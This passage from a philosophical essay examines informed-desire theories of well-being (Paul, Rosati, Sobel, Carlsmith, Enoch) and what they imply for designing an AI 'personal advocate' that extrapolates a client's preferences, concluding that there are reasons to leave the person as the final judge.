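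Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches you something you could not have learned any other way and also changes what you care about. Tasting durian, a pungent fruit, for the first time teaches you something in this way but doesn't usually change what you care about, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Transformative Experience* explains. Paul's main real-life example of an experience that does both is having a first child. In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, Paul (2015) concludes that it is not rational to choose to have a child, or to choose not to, on the basis of what you think it would be like for you. Friends who are parents can describe their own experience, but they can't tell you what yours would be like.

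Several philosophers think this exaggerates our ignorance, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* collects their replies. Someone who has helped raise a much younger sibling may know a good deal about being a parent. Someone else may know what it is like to go without sleep and money, and could imagine the rest by starting from an evening of babysitting. Paul answers that the person who helped raise a sibling may already have had the transformative experience, so becoming a parent would not be transformative for them. None of these replies works well for a person deaf from birth who is deciding whether to gain hearing, since nothing in their life so far is much like hearing.

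Statistics can help only up to a point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example from the philosopher Sarah Moss in which half of all people who give birth call the experience miraculous, but only 10% of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who hasn't decided about the epidural can't say that her own chance is 50%. Other traits that nobody has recorded may matter as much. An advocate could consider far more traits than a doctor or a friend could, but its data could still be missing some that matter.

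An advocate has one advantage over the person making the choice, because it can predict that Maya would be glad to be a parent without knowing what parenthood feels like. A doctor can similarly predict that a drug will relieve pain without having taken it. If extrapolation is evidence, the part of Paul's argument about not knowing what an experience is like depends on how good the predictions are.

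The part about changing what one cares about is harder to answer. Suppose the advocate predicts everything correctly and finds that Maya would give these ratings to the two lives:

| Version of Maya | Life with a child | Life without a child |
|---|---|---|
| Now, at 35 | 5 | 6 |
| At 60, with a child | 9 | 4 |
| At 60, without a child | 3 | 8 |

No fact is missing here. Each older Maya prefers the life she has led, and Maya's choice determines which of them will exist. Under Yudkowsky's rule of judging by present values, she should remain childless, because her present values favor it by 6 to 5. That margin seems a very slight reason to set aside a love that would last the rest of her life. But if an advocate counts that later love at full strength, it is hard to see why it shouldn't count an addict's love of heroin the same way.

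The difference may be what the person now thinks of the change itself. Yudkowsky, when sober, is horrified by the prospect of becoming someone who lives for the next dose. Maya may like the idea of becoming someone who loves a child, even though she doesn't much want one today. An advocate could give weight to a later self's view if the present self would be content to become that person. This rule separates the two cases fairly well, but it gives no answer if Maya has no opinion about becoming that kind of person, and predicting her feelings more accurately would not provide one. The advocate could then only tell her how she would probably feel on each path and let her choose.

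### An adviser the person need not listen to

Even if one informed self could appreciate every life, the actual person might have no reason to take that self's advice. Connie Rosati argued this in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995). She held that something can be good for a person only if it connects with what that person is able to care about. Norlin (1995), who reviewed the article, describes someone who freely points out her friends' faults. Her informed self must be able to feel for her friends to understand how much this hurts them. If she has no such sympathy herself, she may not care what this more sympathetic self wants her to do. Norlin compares her to someone who hates chocolate and hears that an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of herself recommends the chocolate pie.

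Rosati was not certain how much this proved. She allowed that the informed self need not be the same person in the ordinary sense, and that we could accept its authority if it addressed the concerns that made us want better information. But she worried that so much learning could give the informed self traits that the actual person would find repugnant. For example, someone who had absorbed every detail of human suffering might become indifferent to it.

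Others have attacked the assumption that a person's good must be something they can care about. Sarch (2011) examines five arguments Rosati gives for it and finds that none succeeds. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu answers the related charge that the full-information account identifies people with their present motives and so leaves no room for ideals that conflict with those motives. Beaulieu counts a person's ideals among their motives. The tactless woman might then have a reason to listen after all, if she would like to be kinder.

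If extrapolation is only evidence, the informed self doesn't need authority of this kind. A smoke alarm gives you a reason to leave the house even though it shares none of your concerns. An advocate can use the sympathetic self to find out that the woman is losing her friends, which she may care about for reasons of her own. But it can't use that self's wishes as evidence of what is good for her unless it has reason to think the added sympathy makes them a better guide to her good, and not just kinder to other people.

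Rosati's second argument is closer to Sobel's. Comparing a life of close attention to others with a life of stubborn insensitivity requires you to become a different person, whereas choosing between peach and liquorice ice cream doesn't. Normal people can fully appreciate either life only if they already have the right character for it. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to change character so completely that it would have no personality from which to prefer either. Norlin thinks Rosati shows that this adviser is very hard to imagine, but not impossible. Norlin also notes that both of Rosati's arguments are about knowing everything, so they don't apply to an account based only on what a person would want if she knew all she was capable of knowing. This more modest standard suits an advocate well because it limits how much the informed self can differ from the person.

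Railton tried to keep the two apart in another way, by asking what the informed self would want the actual person to want. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, argues that this creates a new problem, because the informed self needs some standard for adjusting his own wishes to suit the actual person. Suppose a labourer's informed self has learned mathematics and loves proving theorems. He can't just pass on his own wishes to the labourer. He might leave out whatever the labourer wouldn't enjoy, or he might simply be benevolent. But a benevolent adviser wants what is good for the other person, which is what the theory was supposed to explain.

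The circularity means we can't define a person's good as what their informed self would want, but an advocate could still use the informed self's advice as evidence. When we ask a kind and well-informed friend for advice, we rely on the friend's own idea of what is good for us, and the advice can still be useful. Its usefulness depends on whether that idea is right, so the advocate would be relying on its model of the informed self for moral judgement as well as for facts.

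Shemmer's other argument is about what an adviser can reasonably recommend. Your informed self might undergo a religious conversion that the evidence permits but does not require. It would then want you to convert too, but from your position it would be unreasonable to convert just because you heard about it. Shemmer concludes that what the informed self can reasonably want for you depends on what it could reliably convey to you. On this view, Yudkowsky's distance would be a reason for caution and would also limit which advice makes sense at all. Shemmer thinks this restriction falls short of what we ordinarily mean by a person's good, because some things that are good for people are hard to justify to them beforehand. An advocate could accept the restriction as a rule about what to recommend without accepting it as a theory of well-being.

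### Better off dead

Sobel's fourth objection is that an informed self might look at the actual person with horror. After a life of perfect understanding, an ordinary human life might seem as bad as severe brain damage seems to us, and the informed self might decide that the person would be better off dead. Sobel worries that the informed self would judge the ordinary life by how far it falls short of the informed self's own life, rather than by how good it is for the person living it, though he doesn't deny that death is sometimes better for someone.

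Yudkowsky suspects that this comes from feeling losses more strongly than gains, the same habit that keeps Ben in whichever flat he has. If the AI corrected for this habit, as Yudkowsky plans, the informed self would no longer feel the actual person's life as a terrible loss. It would also recognise that improvements that look trivial to it would delight the person.

An informed self that feels losses strongly would judge death better than an ordinary life only if it also measured the two inconsistently. Suppose death is worth 0, an ordinary life 6 and the informed self's life 100. Measured from 100, the ordinary life is a loss of 94, which counts as −188 when losses count double. Death is a loss of 100, which counts as −200, so the ordinary life is still better. Death comes out ahead only if the informed self measures the ordinary life against its own life but treats death as a neutral 0.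 That is a plain mistake, and putting all the outcomes on one scale, as Yudkowsky's plan would, removes it. The plan therefore looks like a good reply to the bias that worried Sobel, provided that an AI can find the right scale.

One commenter on the article suggested that, instead of recommending death, the informed self would recommend raising the person to its own level. The commenter thought this should be possible because somebody has already created the informed self. But an advocate might be able to predict what Maya would want with a better mind without being able to give her one.

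A recommendation of death would be weak evidence in any case that death was good for the person. It would come from a model that differs greatly from the actual person, and it would conflict with what nearly everyone in ordinary circumstances believes about their own life. A mistake would also be irreversible. An advocate that reached this conclusion about a healthy, contented person would have much more reason to think its extrapolation had failed than to believe the conclusion.

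### Letting the selves vote

crazy88 and the co-author offer a single model to answer most of these objections. They take the idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had suggested an imaginary parliament as a way to decide what to do when one is unsure which moral theory is right. In their version, an AI simulates many versions of one person, starting from different ages and following different paths through life. It appoints some of them to a parliament, where they vote on the person's choices and make trades with each other.

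Suppose Maya's parliament has three members and has to choose between law and teaching. Each member has followed a different path for ten years, and each rates the two careers for the actual Maya:

| Version of Maya | Law | Teaching | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| After ten more years in law | 8 | 3 | Law |
| After ten years of teaching | 5 | 7 | Teaching |
| After ten years at home with children | 5 | 6 | Teaching |
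| Total | 18 | 16 | |

If each self gets one vote, teaching wins by two to one. If the AI adds up their ratings instead, law wins by 18 to 16, because the lawyer has the strongest feelings. But she may just use bigger numbers than the others. If the AI halves her ratings to allow for this, teaching wins by 14.5 to 14.

The AI could also weight the votes by how likely Maya is to follow each path if left alone. If the chances are 60%, 25% and 15%, law wins by 60 to 40. This rule gives the most power to the person Maya was already most likely to become, so it will rarely recommend a change. If the AI instead replaces the mother with a Maya who spent ten years as a judge and favours law, law wins by two to one under the simplest rule. The actual Maya is the same in all of these cases.

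Trading lets members give way on what matters less to them, but it can still fail to produce a stable decision. Suppose the parliament must also choose between full-time work and a four-day week. The lawyer and the teacher slightly prefer full-time work, while the mother cares far more about the four-day week than about either career. Separate votes produce full-time teaching. The lawyer then offers to support the four-day week if the mother will support law, and both prefer this to full-time teaching. But the teacher can offer the mother a four-day week with teaching, which she likes even more. The lawyer and the teacher both prefer teaching full-time to teaching with a four-day week, so they then vote to return to full-time teaching.

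Each of these packages loses to another by two to one, so the result depends on who makes the last offer. Each member's preferences are consistent, but the majority's preferences are circular, like those of the person choosing pizza toppings. A parliament therefore needs a rule for ending the bargaining, and Maya's career can depend on which rule it uses.

crazy88 and the co-author say that the parliament avoids Sobel's first three objections. That is right about the two that depend on memory-wiping, because each member lives only one life. It is too generous about the first. The parliament does produce an answer when the selves disagree, but the answer comes partly from its rules, and the problem of comparing the strength of different selves' wishes returns as soon as the votes carry weights. One reader asked why a parliament should settle comparisons within a person when nobody thinks that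 it settles them between people.

The proposal's best defence is that its authors would consider themselves better informed about what they value if they knew how their own parliaments had voted. This is plausible, but it supports a different use of the votes, as evidence. Maya would learn a lot from hearing that 97 of 100 versions of her wanted peace with her brother, whatever paths they had followed, but much less from hearing that teaching had beaten law by one vote. Her advocate should therefore show her how the votes divided and why. It could act with some confidence when nearly any reasonable set of rules gave the same result.

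Those who proposed the parliament accept that the fourth objection still applies to it. A member who has lived a vastly better life could misjudge an ordinary one, so the parliament would need Yudkowsky's correction or something like it. No member has lived all the lives, so each may also overrate or underrate what is special about its own. Yudkowsky's worry about conscious models applies on a larger scale, since an AI might create and end a hundred people to advise one. Cruder simulations would avoid this but would be less reliable guides to what Maya would think.

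The paper also raises a worry about "a vote by the mad". If most of Maya's possible paths would damage her mind, a randomly selected parliament would consist mostly of damaged versions of her, and somebody would have to exclude them. A version who lives for heroin clearly should not have a vote. But another version might have joined a strict religious order, given away her savings and stopped speaking to her brother, and might say that she had never been so happy or seen so clearly. A designer who shared her faith would probably admit her, and one who didn't might exclude her.

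## The objection that nothing picks out the right way to extrapolate

A designer who decides whether the converted Maya gets a vote partly decides what Maya's informed preferences are. In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021) argues that extrapolation involves choices like this at every stage, and he doubts that anything determines which choices are right. Sobel worried that a person's informed selves would disagree. Carlsmith's worry applies even to a single informed self, which might have been produced in the wrong way.

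He is examining the view, which had been roughly his own best guess about ethics, that a thing is valuable for you if, and because, an idealised version of you would value it. This view covers everything a person has reason to care about, which is more than the person's own good. But an account of a person's own good can use the informed self in the same way, so most of the argument also applies to the advocate.

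### No stored values to hold fixed

Carlsmith starts with Clippy, an imaginary robot whose programmers wrote its goal of making paperclips in one place in its code. They can give Clippy more knowledge and intelligence, then reread that part of the code to check that the goal hasn't changed.

The calculation about Ann's glass of water treated her like Clippy, because it kept her values fixed while the AI replaced her beliefs. Carlsmith thinks people have no separate set of values that an AI could read. Their beliefs, values and habits of thought form "a jumbled, interconnected mess", and the extrapolation procedure has to turn this into something as definite as Clippy's goal. A designer can't require the procedure to leave the person's values unchanged, because there is no definite set of values until the procedure has finished.

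He admits that this is open to dispute, and it seems truer of some values than others. Almost nothing Ann could learn would change her wish not to be poisoned, so an advocate can safely treat it as fixed. Maya's ambition is harder to isolate because it may combine a love of the law, a belief about what her father would have admired and a habit of competing. Someone has to decide which of these to correct and which to keep.

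### Insight or brainwashing

Full information about every option would require a mind far larger than any human's. Carlsmith therefore pictures his informed self as "galaxy Joe", who has the best possible galaxy-sized brain. Galaxy Joe shows him an ideal world in which patterns of light bounce between tiny mirror-like machines, computing something humans have no concept of. Galaxy Joe says it is a little like happiness, though probably not conscious. Carlsmith could instead create a world of happy puppies, and he can see the appeal, but galaxy Joe tells him that choosing the puppies would be a ridiculous mistake.

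Carlsmith would agree with galaxy Joe if he went through the same enhancement. But people who have had their minds changed usually agree with the result, so he couldn't infer from his agreement whether galaxy Joe has found something precious or become an alien with a human past.

The same doubt arises without any enhancement. Suppose a novel with no falsehoods or errors of logic regularly turns its readers into egoists. You think of yourself as an altruist, and you learn that it would convert you too. Now you would call that brainwashing, but after reading the novel you would say it had shown you a more compelling way to live. An advocate that extrapolates what you would want after reading everything has to include the novel or leave it out, and your informed preferences depend on which it does.

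One test is whether the persuasion would have worked whatever its message was. A pattern of pixels that could make someone believe anything fails this test, and it is a bad source of beliefs. But Carlsmith points out that much ordinary attachment fails too, since people raised in another town would have become attached to that town instead. A method that works for any message is also suspect mainly when there is a truth it might miss, and on this objection there is none. And the novel passes the test, because it persuades people through its content.

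Carlsmith considers three ways to decide such cases. The designer could find a procedure that is right for everyone, use the procedure the person now favours, or use the one the person would favour if better informed.

### A procedure that is right for everyone

Full information is the most promising candidate, because it prevents mistakes about how to get what one wants. In Carlsmith's example, Alfred wants his puppy Doggo to be happy, but would stop caring about its happiness if he knew that Doggo was a robot without feelings. But of the eight people Carlsmith describes to show the appeal of idealising, only Alfred fits this pattern neatly. Denny and Harriet, for example, aren't wrong about how to get something. Denny already knows that the price of a grand piano could save several lives, and would give the money away only if he imagined those lives more vividly. Harriet wants a colleague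 to suffer and wishes she didn't want that.

Another reason to favour full information is that someone who knew everything would have no cause to put off a decision in case they learned something new. Carlsmith has some sympathy with this, but he notes that it fits poorly with the view he is examining. Many of that view's supporters accept David Hume's claim that no one can work out from facts alone what to want for its own sake. If Hume is right, Denny could learn everything about malaria and pianos and still have to weigh his music against the lives of strangers.

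Giving a person full information may also change them too much. One could in principle start with an ant and build a godlike mind, but it would be strange to treat that mind's opinions as what the ant had really valued. Most people also wouldn't consult a godlike version of their dog about whether to have the dog put down. Carlsmith asks what makes humans different. A plausible answer is that humans, unlike ants, have views about which changes to themselves would be improvements. But accepting that answer means giving up on a procedure that is right whatever the person thinks of it.

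Any procedure more detailed than "learn everything" needs further choices. Many philosophers recommend adjusting general principles and judgements about particular cases until they fit together, a state they call reflective equilibrium, but somebody has to decide how much a simple principle counts against a strong intuition. Scientists can prefer simple theories if those theories tend to be true, but Carlsmith questions borrowing their standard here, asking in a later essay, "Why would we import map-making norms into a domain with no territory?" The common advice to trust what one thinks in a calm moment also involves a choice, since someone angry from watching a bully may see the situation better because of that anger.

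### The procedure the person favours

A designer could answer these questions by asking the person. If Maya trusts her calm judgement more than her angry one, the advocate would extrapolate from her calm judgement. Yudkowsky relied on this idea when he let Fred's wish to be free of hatred count against his wish to kill Steve.

People can be as divided about how to reflect as they are about what to do. Maya may admire both the impartial judge and the passionate campaigner. Telling her to settle this by the best method of reflection is, in Carlsmith's comparison, like telling a group that disagrees about voting rules to vote on them using the best rule. Carlsmith also doubts that she already follows some method, without being able to state it, that an AI could simply run to the end, because a person might set up their reflection differently depending on the weather or what they had for breakfast.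 If asked which morning's choice represented them best, their answer might also depend on the morning.

He also asks why wishes about one's own desires should have priority. Harriet's malice is a desire, and so is her wish to be rid of it. It seems right to side with the wish, but perhaps only because it fits with much else she cares about, such as her friendships and her opinion of herself. If she had read a business book and briefly wished to be more ruthless, that would also be a wish about her desires, and an advocate should give it very little weight. On this view, the advocate has to judge how well a wish fits with the rest of what the person cares about, and can't simply favour wishes about desires.

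The remaining problem is that people's present views about how to reflect could be mistaken. Some people would choose to stop inquiring early and lock in what they already believe. Others would happily look at the mind-altering pixels. If we took the rules of the procedure from their present attitudes, we could never count these choices as errors. One might reply that they wouldn't choose such a procedure if they were better informed.

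### The procedure the informed person would favour

This suggestion is circular unless someone first specifies how the person is to become better informed. A designer could require only that the informed self approve of the procedure that produced it, but that requirement is too easy to satisfy, because someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips would approve of the brainwashing.

Adding more checks doesn't end the circularity. Suppose a person's good is whatever ten copies of them would choose after a thousand years of thought, with every step approved by ten more copies who had also thought about it for a thousand years. Carlsmith asks why not use a hundred copies, or add another layer of checking. To him, this feels like a game of naming the largest number. Faster computers would not help, because the procedure is meant to define the right answer, and he can always think of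 a better definition.

A commenter on the essay proposed extrapolating in small steps, with the person at each step approving the next, beginning with obvious repairs such as removing threats and pressure. Carlsmith thought it reasonable to defer to this version. Suppose that each step independently has a 99% chance of being one the original person would accept if they could see it clearly. The chance that they would accept all of the first 10 steps is about 90%, but the chance that they would accept all of the first 100 is only about 37%. An advocate therefore has a good reason to start extrapolating in small steps and a reason to stop fairly soon, but no way to identify the right stopping point from this method alone.

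### When the order of arguments decides the outcome

The same facts and arguments can lead to different results if people meet them in a different order, as often happens in ordinary life. Carlsmith imagines that you meet Suzy, who loves the Stoics and is about to start a medical residency. You move to Delaware with her, read Seneca and fall in with libertarians. If you had met someone else first, you might have read the same books later and thought little of them.

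Another of his characters, Giovanni, shows how the effect could work. Giovanni is inclined to accept three claims:

- It is wrong to let a child drown in order to save an expensive suit.
- It is fine to buy the suit instead of giving the money to save a distant child.
- There is no morally relevant difference between the two cases.

Any two of these claims are consistent, but all three together are not. Suppose he finds them equally plausible, considers them one at a time, and accepts each one unless it contradicts what he has already accepted. He will then reject whichever claim he considers last.

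| Claim considered last | What Giovanni concludes |
|---|---|
| There is no relevant difference | He must save the drowning child but may buy the suit |
| Buying the suit is fine | He must save the drowning child and give the money away |
| Letting the child drown is wrong | He may buy the suit and may let the child drown |

A defender of extrapolation can reply that a well-informed Giovanni would know about this effect. Most people don't want their values to depend on the order in which they happened to hear arguments, so he would keep reflecting until the order stopped mattering.

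Noticing the problem doesn't solve it. There are six possible orders, and each claim survives in four of them. If Giovanni keeps whatever survives in most orders, he keeps all three claims, and they still conflict. He could instead give up the claim he finds least convincing. Carlsmith's original Giovanni finds the third claim weakest, so for him the order need not matter. But this works only if how convincing he finds each claim doesn't depend on what he has just read.

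Some people will also notice an order effect and not mind it. A man may know that he would have married another woman if he had met her first, and love his wife no less. And even if the reply is right that every version of a person would reflect until their values were stable, different versions could settle on different values.

Yudkowsky's rule of acting only where the extrapolated versions agree handles this better. An advocate could vary the order of the arguments in its model and treat any differences in the conclusions as spread. It would then tell Giovanni that the model concludes that saving the drowning child is his duty in four of the six orders, and that he needs to think about the other two himself. But it would have nothing more to tell him about a question he wanted help with.

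### Whether a correction needs a truth to aim at

Enoch's comparison with the watch suggests why these difficulties arise, since a watch is worth repairing only if there is a correct time for it to show. According to Sobel, *Why Idealize?* (2005) presents a dilemma for anyone who thinks that desires make things good for people. Relying on actual desires has an obvious rationale, since it ties people's good to what moves them, but it gives the wrong answer whenever those desires are misinformed. Relying on corrected desires gives better answers, but in Enoch's view nobody can then explain why the correction matters.

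Enoch argues that getting better answers isn't enough to defend the correction, because one could construct many different theories that gave the same answers. He also denies that it is enough that people ordinarily try to imagine an option fully before they trust their desire for it. He thinks they do this because they implicitly believe in a truth about value and are trying to find it. But he concedes that someone who openly proposes to revise the ordinary idea of value, instead of describing it, is in a better position to defend the correction. Sobel observes that many leading defenders of informed desire have presented their theories this way, so the concession considerably weakens Enoch's conclusion.

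Sobel's own answer, as in the ice-cream example, is that the correction aims at the truth about what an option would be like. Suppose a woman desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart and doesn't know that the two of them are incompatible. The marriage she wants isn't one she could have with him, so it makes sense to ask what she would want if she knew what their marriage would really be like. Sobel also finds it odd to suspect defenders of rigging the procedure to get the answers they wanted, since its results are so hard to work out.

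This is a good defence of telling the woman what her marriage would be like, but it doesn't obviously justify making her calmer, more consistent or much more intelligent, unless these changes also help her to see the options as they are. By the same reasoning, the informed self should read the egoist novel if it accurately conveys what a selfish life is like, but there is no reason to include it if it works by flattering the reader.

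In another paper, Sobel distinguishes idealisations that require people to want what is worth wanting from procedural ones, which require things like consistency or accurate forecasts. He says a procedural idealisation should not directly rule out any option as something the person might value. So a designer who relied on his defence could not exclude the novel merely because it produces egoists.

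Enoch replied to Sobel in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. The philosopher Dale Dorsey argues that both critics and defenders have failed to see that idealisation can play very different roles in a theory of this kind. That distinction is useful for an advocate, because a reason to correct a forecast is not automatically a reason to settle a conflict between two things a person values.

### If a person's good is objective

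If there were an objective fact about what is good for a person, the right procedure would be the one that identified it most accurately. A designer could then say that the egoist novel misleads its readers if concern for others is part of a good life, even though they all end up grateful for it. Carlsmith's question about galaxy Joe would also have an answer, even if no one could find it.

But the advocate would still need a way to find out which procedures are accurate. The owner of a watch can check it against other clocks, and a designer could similarly test procedures on cases that nearly everyone agrees about, such as whether it is bad for people to be deceived by their friends. Suppose two procedures each give the accepted answer in 98 of 100 such cases, but only one of them includes the novel. The test gives no reason to prefer either, because they differ only in cases that have no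 accepted answer.

One reader suggested to Carlsmith that the informed self might serve as a stopgap until someone works out the real nature of morality. Carlsmith replied with an argument he had once found attractive. If informed selves always recognise objective value, following them leads to the truth. If they sometimes miss it, reflection is still the best method available. If their attitudes make things valuable, following them is right by definition. He still has some sympathy with this argument, but now doubts that there is a well-defined procedure to follow in any of the three cases.

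The second possibility, that a person's informed self could be wrong about that person's good, matters most for an advocate. An objective-list theorist would say this of an informed man who still prefers counting blades of grass to mathematics. If an advocate knew the list was correct, it would have a reason to steer him towards mathematics, though he might never accept that reason, however much he learned. It would know what is good for him from moral theory and facts about his talents, and his extrapolated preferences would be at most one piece of evidence.

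An objective theory would not entirely remove the need for the person's preferences. Few people have time to pursue every good on Parfit's list fully, and if two lives did equally well by the list, his preferences might be the only reason to choose one over the other. A hedonistic theory would leave fewer such choices to his preferences, because the advocate would only have to predict which life would be happier. But it would also imply that a machine producing lifelong bliss was the best thing for nearly everyone, which many people would consider a reason to reject the theory.

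### Choosing which self to trust

Carlsmith concludes that people can't get all of their values by discovering what some other version of themselves would want. Suppose that you should do whatever you would do with full information. If you already have full information, the rule amounts to "do whatever you would do", which leaves the decision to you. He thinks such choices, which create a standard instead of following one, come up throughout the process, not just at the end.

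A friend of Carlsmith's was distressed by the thought that his idealised self might resemble Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith replied that the friend could reject that self, because what he would become under certain conditions is one more fact for him to respond to. Carlsmith treats his own imagined selves as advisers. He would listen carefully to a "ghost" of himself that could go anywhere in space and time but was not much cleverer than he is. If the ghost went on to build a civilisation he couldn't understand, he would trust it less and less.

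He admits he has no worked-out account of how such a choice could avoid being arbitrary. It is also hard to see how an advocate could be reliable about a choice its client hasn't made yet. It could say which lives Maya would probably find satisfying, but if she partly decides who she is by choosing, there may be no fact about which life suits her best before she chooses.

A related answer keeps the informed selves but lets the actual person decide which of them has authority. Extrapolation first removes factual errors and contradictions from every candidate. Since the candidates are then equally free of error, Maya may choose among them by what attracts her now. The self she chooses acts as her trustee, a representative that uses its own judgement of her interests instead of following her requests. People already do something like this when they pick a role model, or turn down a promotion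 because they don't want to become the kind of person who would succeed in the job.

The obvious complaint is that this leaves the final choice to the person whose mistakes made extrapolation necessary. Defenders can reply that extrapolation has already corrected those mistakes, so she can't choose badly, but they can recur when she chooses. She may misjudge what one of the candidates is like, or prefer it because she heard about it first. The proposal also assumes that she knows about all of her possible informed selves at once, which no actual person could, and it yields a definite answer only if there is one she would pick.

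An advocate that tried to predict this imaginary choice would face the order effects again. It could instead describe three or four possible selves to her and let her choose. It would still have a lot of influence, since it would select the candidates and write the descriptions. But she would know she was making a choice, and she could change her mind later.

### Whether the easy cases stay easy

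None of this seems to affect the case of Ann and the bleach. Carlsmith makes a similar point by comparison with the word "bald", which has no exact boundary even though some men are certainly bald. His possible informed selves might disagree about a lot, but hardly any would want to spend his resources on eating bricks. So doing that would be a mistake for him, whichever plausible procedure is right.

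The comparison holds as long as the advocate counts only plausible procedures. If it also counts blows to the head and brainwashing, it can find a version of Carlsmith who wants almost anything, including bricks. Everyone would exclude those procedures, but galaxy Joe is a harder case. He is a version of Carlsmith with more knowledge and intelligence, which most defenders of extrapolation want, yet he rejects something as clearly appealing as a world of happy puppies. An advocate that gave him full authority could become unable to settle many cases that had seemed easy. It can avoid this by relying on informed selves who are still close enough to the person to explain themselves.

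Correcting someone's factual mistake does not always settle what they want. Alfred might learn that Doggo is a robot and go on loving it, as some people love an old car. It would then be unclear whether he had wanted a conscious puppy to be happy or had simply wanted to look after Doggo. Other cases are easy even though the person has no facts wrong. Carlsmith's Ernesto has a hand trapped under a boulder and knows he will die unless he cuts it off. He can't bring himself to do it, but he would want himself to if he could think about it dispassionately. Nearly any reasonable way of extrapolating his wishes gives the same answer.

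A case is therefore easy when the reasonable procedures all give the same answer, and an advocate can test for this by running several of them. It will probably find more agreement about what to avoid than about what to pursue. Versions of Maya who disagree about whether she should choose law, teaching or a move abroad can all agree that she shouldn't become addicted to heroin or sign a contract she has misread.

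Agreement is weaker evidence when the procedures share a fault. Carlsmith raises the possibility of an idea so gripping that it takes over every version of a person on the way to full information, whatever route they follow. The versions would then all agree, and might all be wrong. A more ordinary case is an advocate that has misunderstood Maya from the start. Every procedure it runs will begin from that misunderstanding, and the results may agree for that reason alone.

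## The case for leaving the person as the judge

An advocate that has misunderstood Maya from the start can't discover the mistake by extrapolating from its understanding of her in more ways. Maya might notice it at once if the advocate told her what it thought she wanted. This is one reason to have the advocate learn what a person wants, inform them and negotiate for them, but let the person decide what is good for them.

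Yudkowsky says human helpers should extrapolate a person's volition only a short distance, which largely leaves the person as the judge. In his example, if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it", and nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests. Yudkowsky allows exceptions, such as parents and their children, but calls them dangerous.

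Yudkowsky does not think the rule is safe for a very powerful servant. Suppose someone gives Fred, the hunter-gatherer, a genie. Fred makes a wish, and the genie explains why it is dangerous. Fred indignantly orders the genie to stop talking back. It then grants the wish, which kills him. Yudkowsky sees hardly any moral difference between giving Fred this genie and shooting him.

Here too Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, so the two cases must differ in something other than his consent. One difference is that the islander may not be able to understand the warning. Another is how large the mistake can be. If a friend fetches the wrong box, Fred loses a diamond, while a genie can carry out any mistake he can put into words. An advocate that only advises and bargains is like the friend. One that can also empty a savings account or consent to surgery is closer to the genie, and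 having the last word protects the person less.

### An advocate that bargains

Seb Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* describes an advocate that is mostly of the first kind. Krier works on AI policy at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity. The title refers to the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that people could settle many conflicts privately if bargaining were cheap enough. Krier expects AI agents to make it cheap. The agent for a family whose child has asthma would ask a high price for letting diesel trucks into the street, and a delivery company's agent would either pay it or choose another route.

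This "personal advocate" would learn about its client through long conversations and settings the client adjusts, and would keep learning over time. It would know, for instance, that the client tolerates loud music on Saturdays but not on Sundays, or would share a car to work if this added less than ten minutes. These wishes are much more detailed than an ordinary request, but they are still the client's present wishes, and the advocate can find them without asking what the client's informed self would want.

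Krier accepts that the advocate's model of its client would never be perfect and should change as the client does. Krier thinks the hardest part is designing an agent that is mostly aligned with its user and producing evidence that it is. Krier relies on competition for much of this, because people will leave agents that serve them badly. Competition should correct the faults people notice, but someone whose agent sells their car for too little may never learn what a better agent would have got, and may trust their own agent too much to check.

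The client is the judge only within limits. Krier compares the arrangement to nested dolls, with the law setting the outer boundary, the company that provides the agent setting a narrower one, and the client's own values governing what is left.

Krier leaves open whether agents should correct their clients' biases, which shows how hard it is to keep extrapolation out. Suppose Ben counts every loss double, so he would pay £100 a month for a quiet street but wants £200 a month to give up the quiet he already has. If a builder offers him £150 a month to put up with drilling, an advocate that represents Ben as he is will refuse, while one that corrects for this bias will accept, and Ben will wake to drilling every morning for a sum he would have turned down. If Ben is the judge, the advocate should tell him about the gap between his two prices and let him name his own. That works for one large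 bargain, but Krier expects agents to handle a million tiny ones in the background, and for those the designer has to decide in advance whether to correct for Ben's bias.

An advocate can leave the person as the judge without obeying every request. In another of Krier's examples, a health insurer offers a lower premium to anyone who authorises their own agent to discourage them from buying sugary food. The agent then works against the client's momentary preferences with the client's permission. This arrangement is attractive because the person has chosen to be corrected. It becomes harder to apply when Ben, hungry at the checkout, tells his advocate to cancel the deal, since the advocate must then decide whether to follow his earlier agreement or his new instruction.

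### Knowledge that people can't put into words

Krier's main argument for leaving decisions with individuals comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. In his 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek argued that practically everyone has some advantage over everyone else, because each person knows circumstances of time and place that others don't. Others can benefit from this knowledge only if that person makes the decisions that depend on it. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026), which reconstructs the argument, adds that such knowledge is often tacit, so people can use it without being able to state it as rules, and that circumstances change so fast that a distant planner would react too late even if the information arrived.

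Maya has a lot of knowledge like this. She knows how she feels on Sunday evenings before a week at the firm, and that her brother goes quiet when he is about to apologise. She might not mention either if asked to describe her values, and she might not be able to say why one flat feels like home and another doesn't.

Hayek was arguing against central planning of a whole economy, and an advocate is in a much better position than a planner. It has one client, and with her permission it could read her messages and be available all day, so it would have much less trouble collecting local facts and reacting in time. Tacit knowledge is harder to acquire, but an advocate may be able to learn some of it too. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) reports that language models can uncover experts' tacit knowledge from their behaviour and put it into words that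 help novices. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) points out that AI systems must already have acquired some tacit knowledge, since nobody could understand ordinary language without it.

The second paper also gives two reasons for caution. First, some tacit knowledge comes from having a body, and it is unclear how much of that a language model can pick up. Second, developers often train a model against an automatic score that stands in for human preferences. If the score leaves out preferences people can't articulate, training pushes the model away from them. An advocate trained to satisfy Maya's stated preferences about flats might find her one that meets every item on her list but that she dislikes as soon as she walks in.

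An expert's unspoken rules are also easier to check than the ones people use to judge their own lives. If a model extracts a doctor's rules for diagnosis, later test results show whether the rules work. If an advocate extracts Maya's rules for choosing a home, the main check is whether she is content there, so she remains the judge of the result even if the advocate made the choice.

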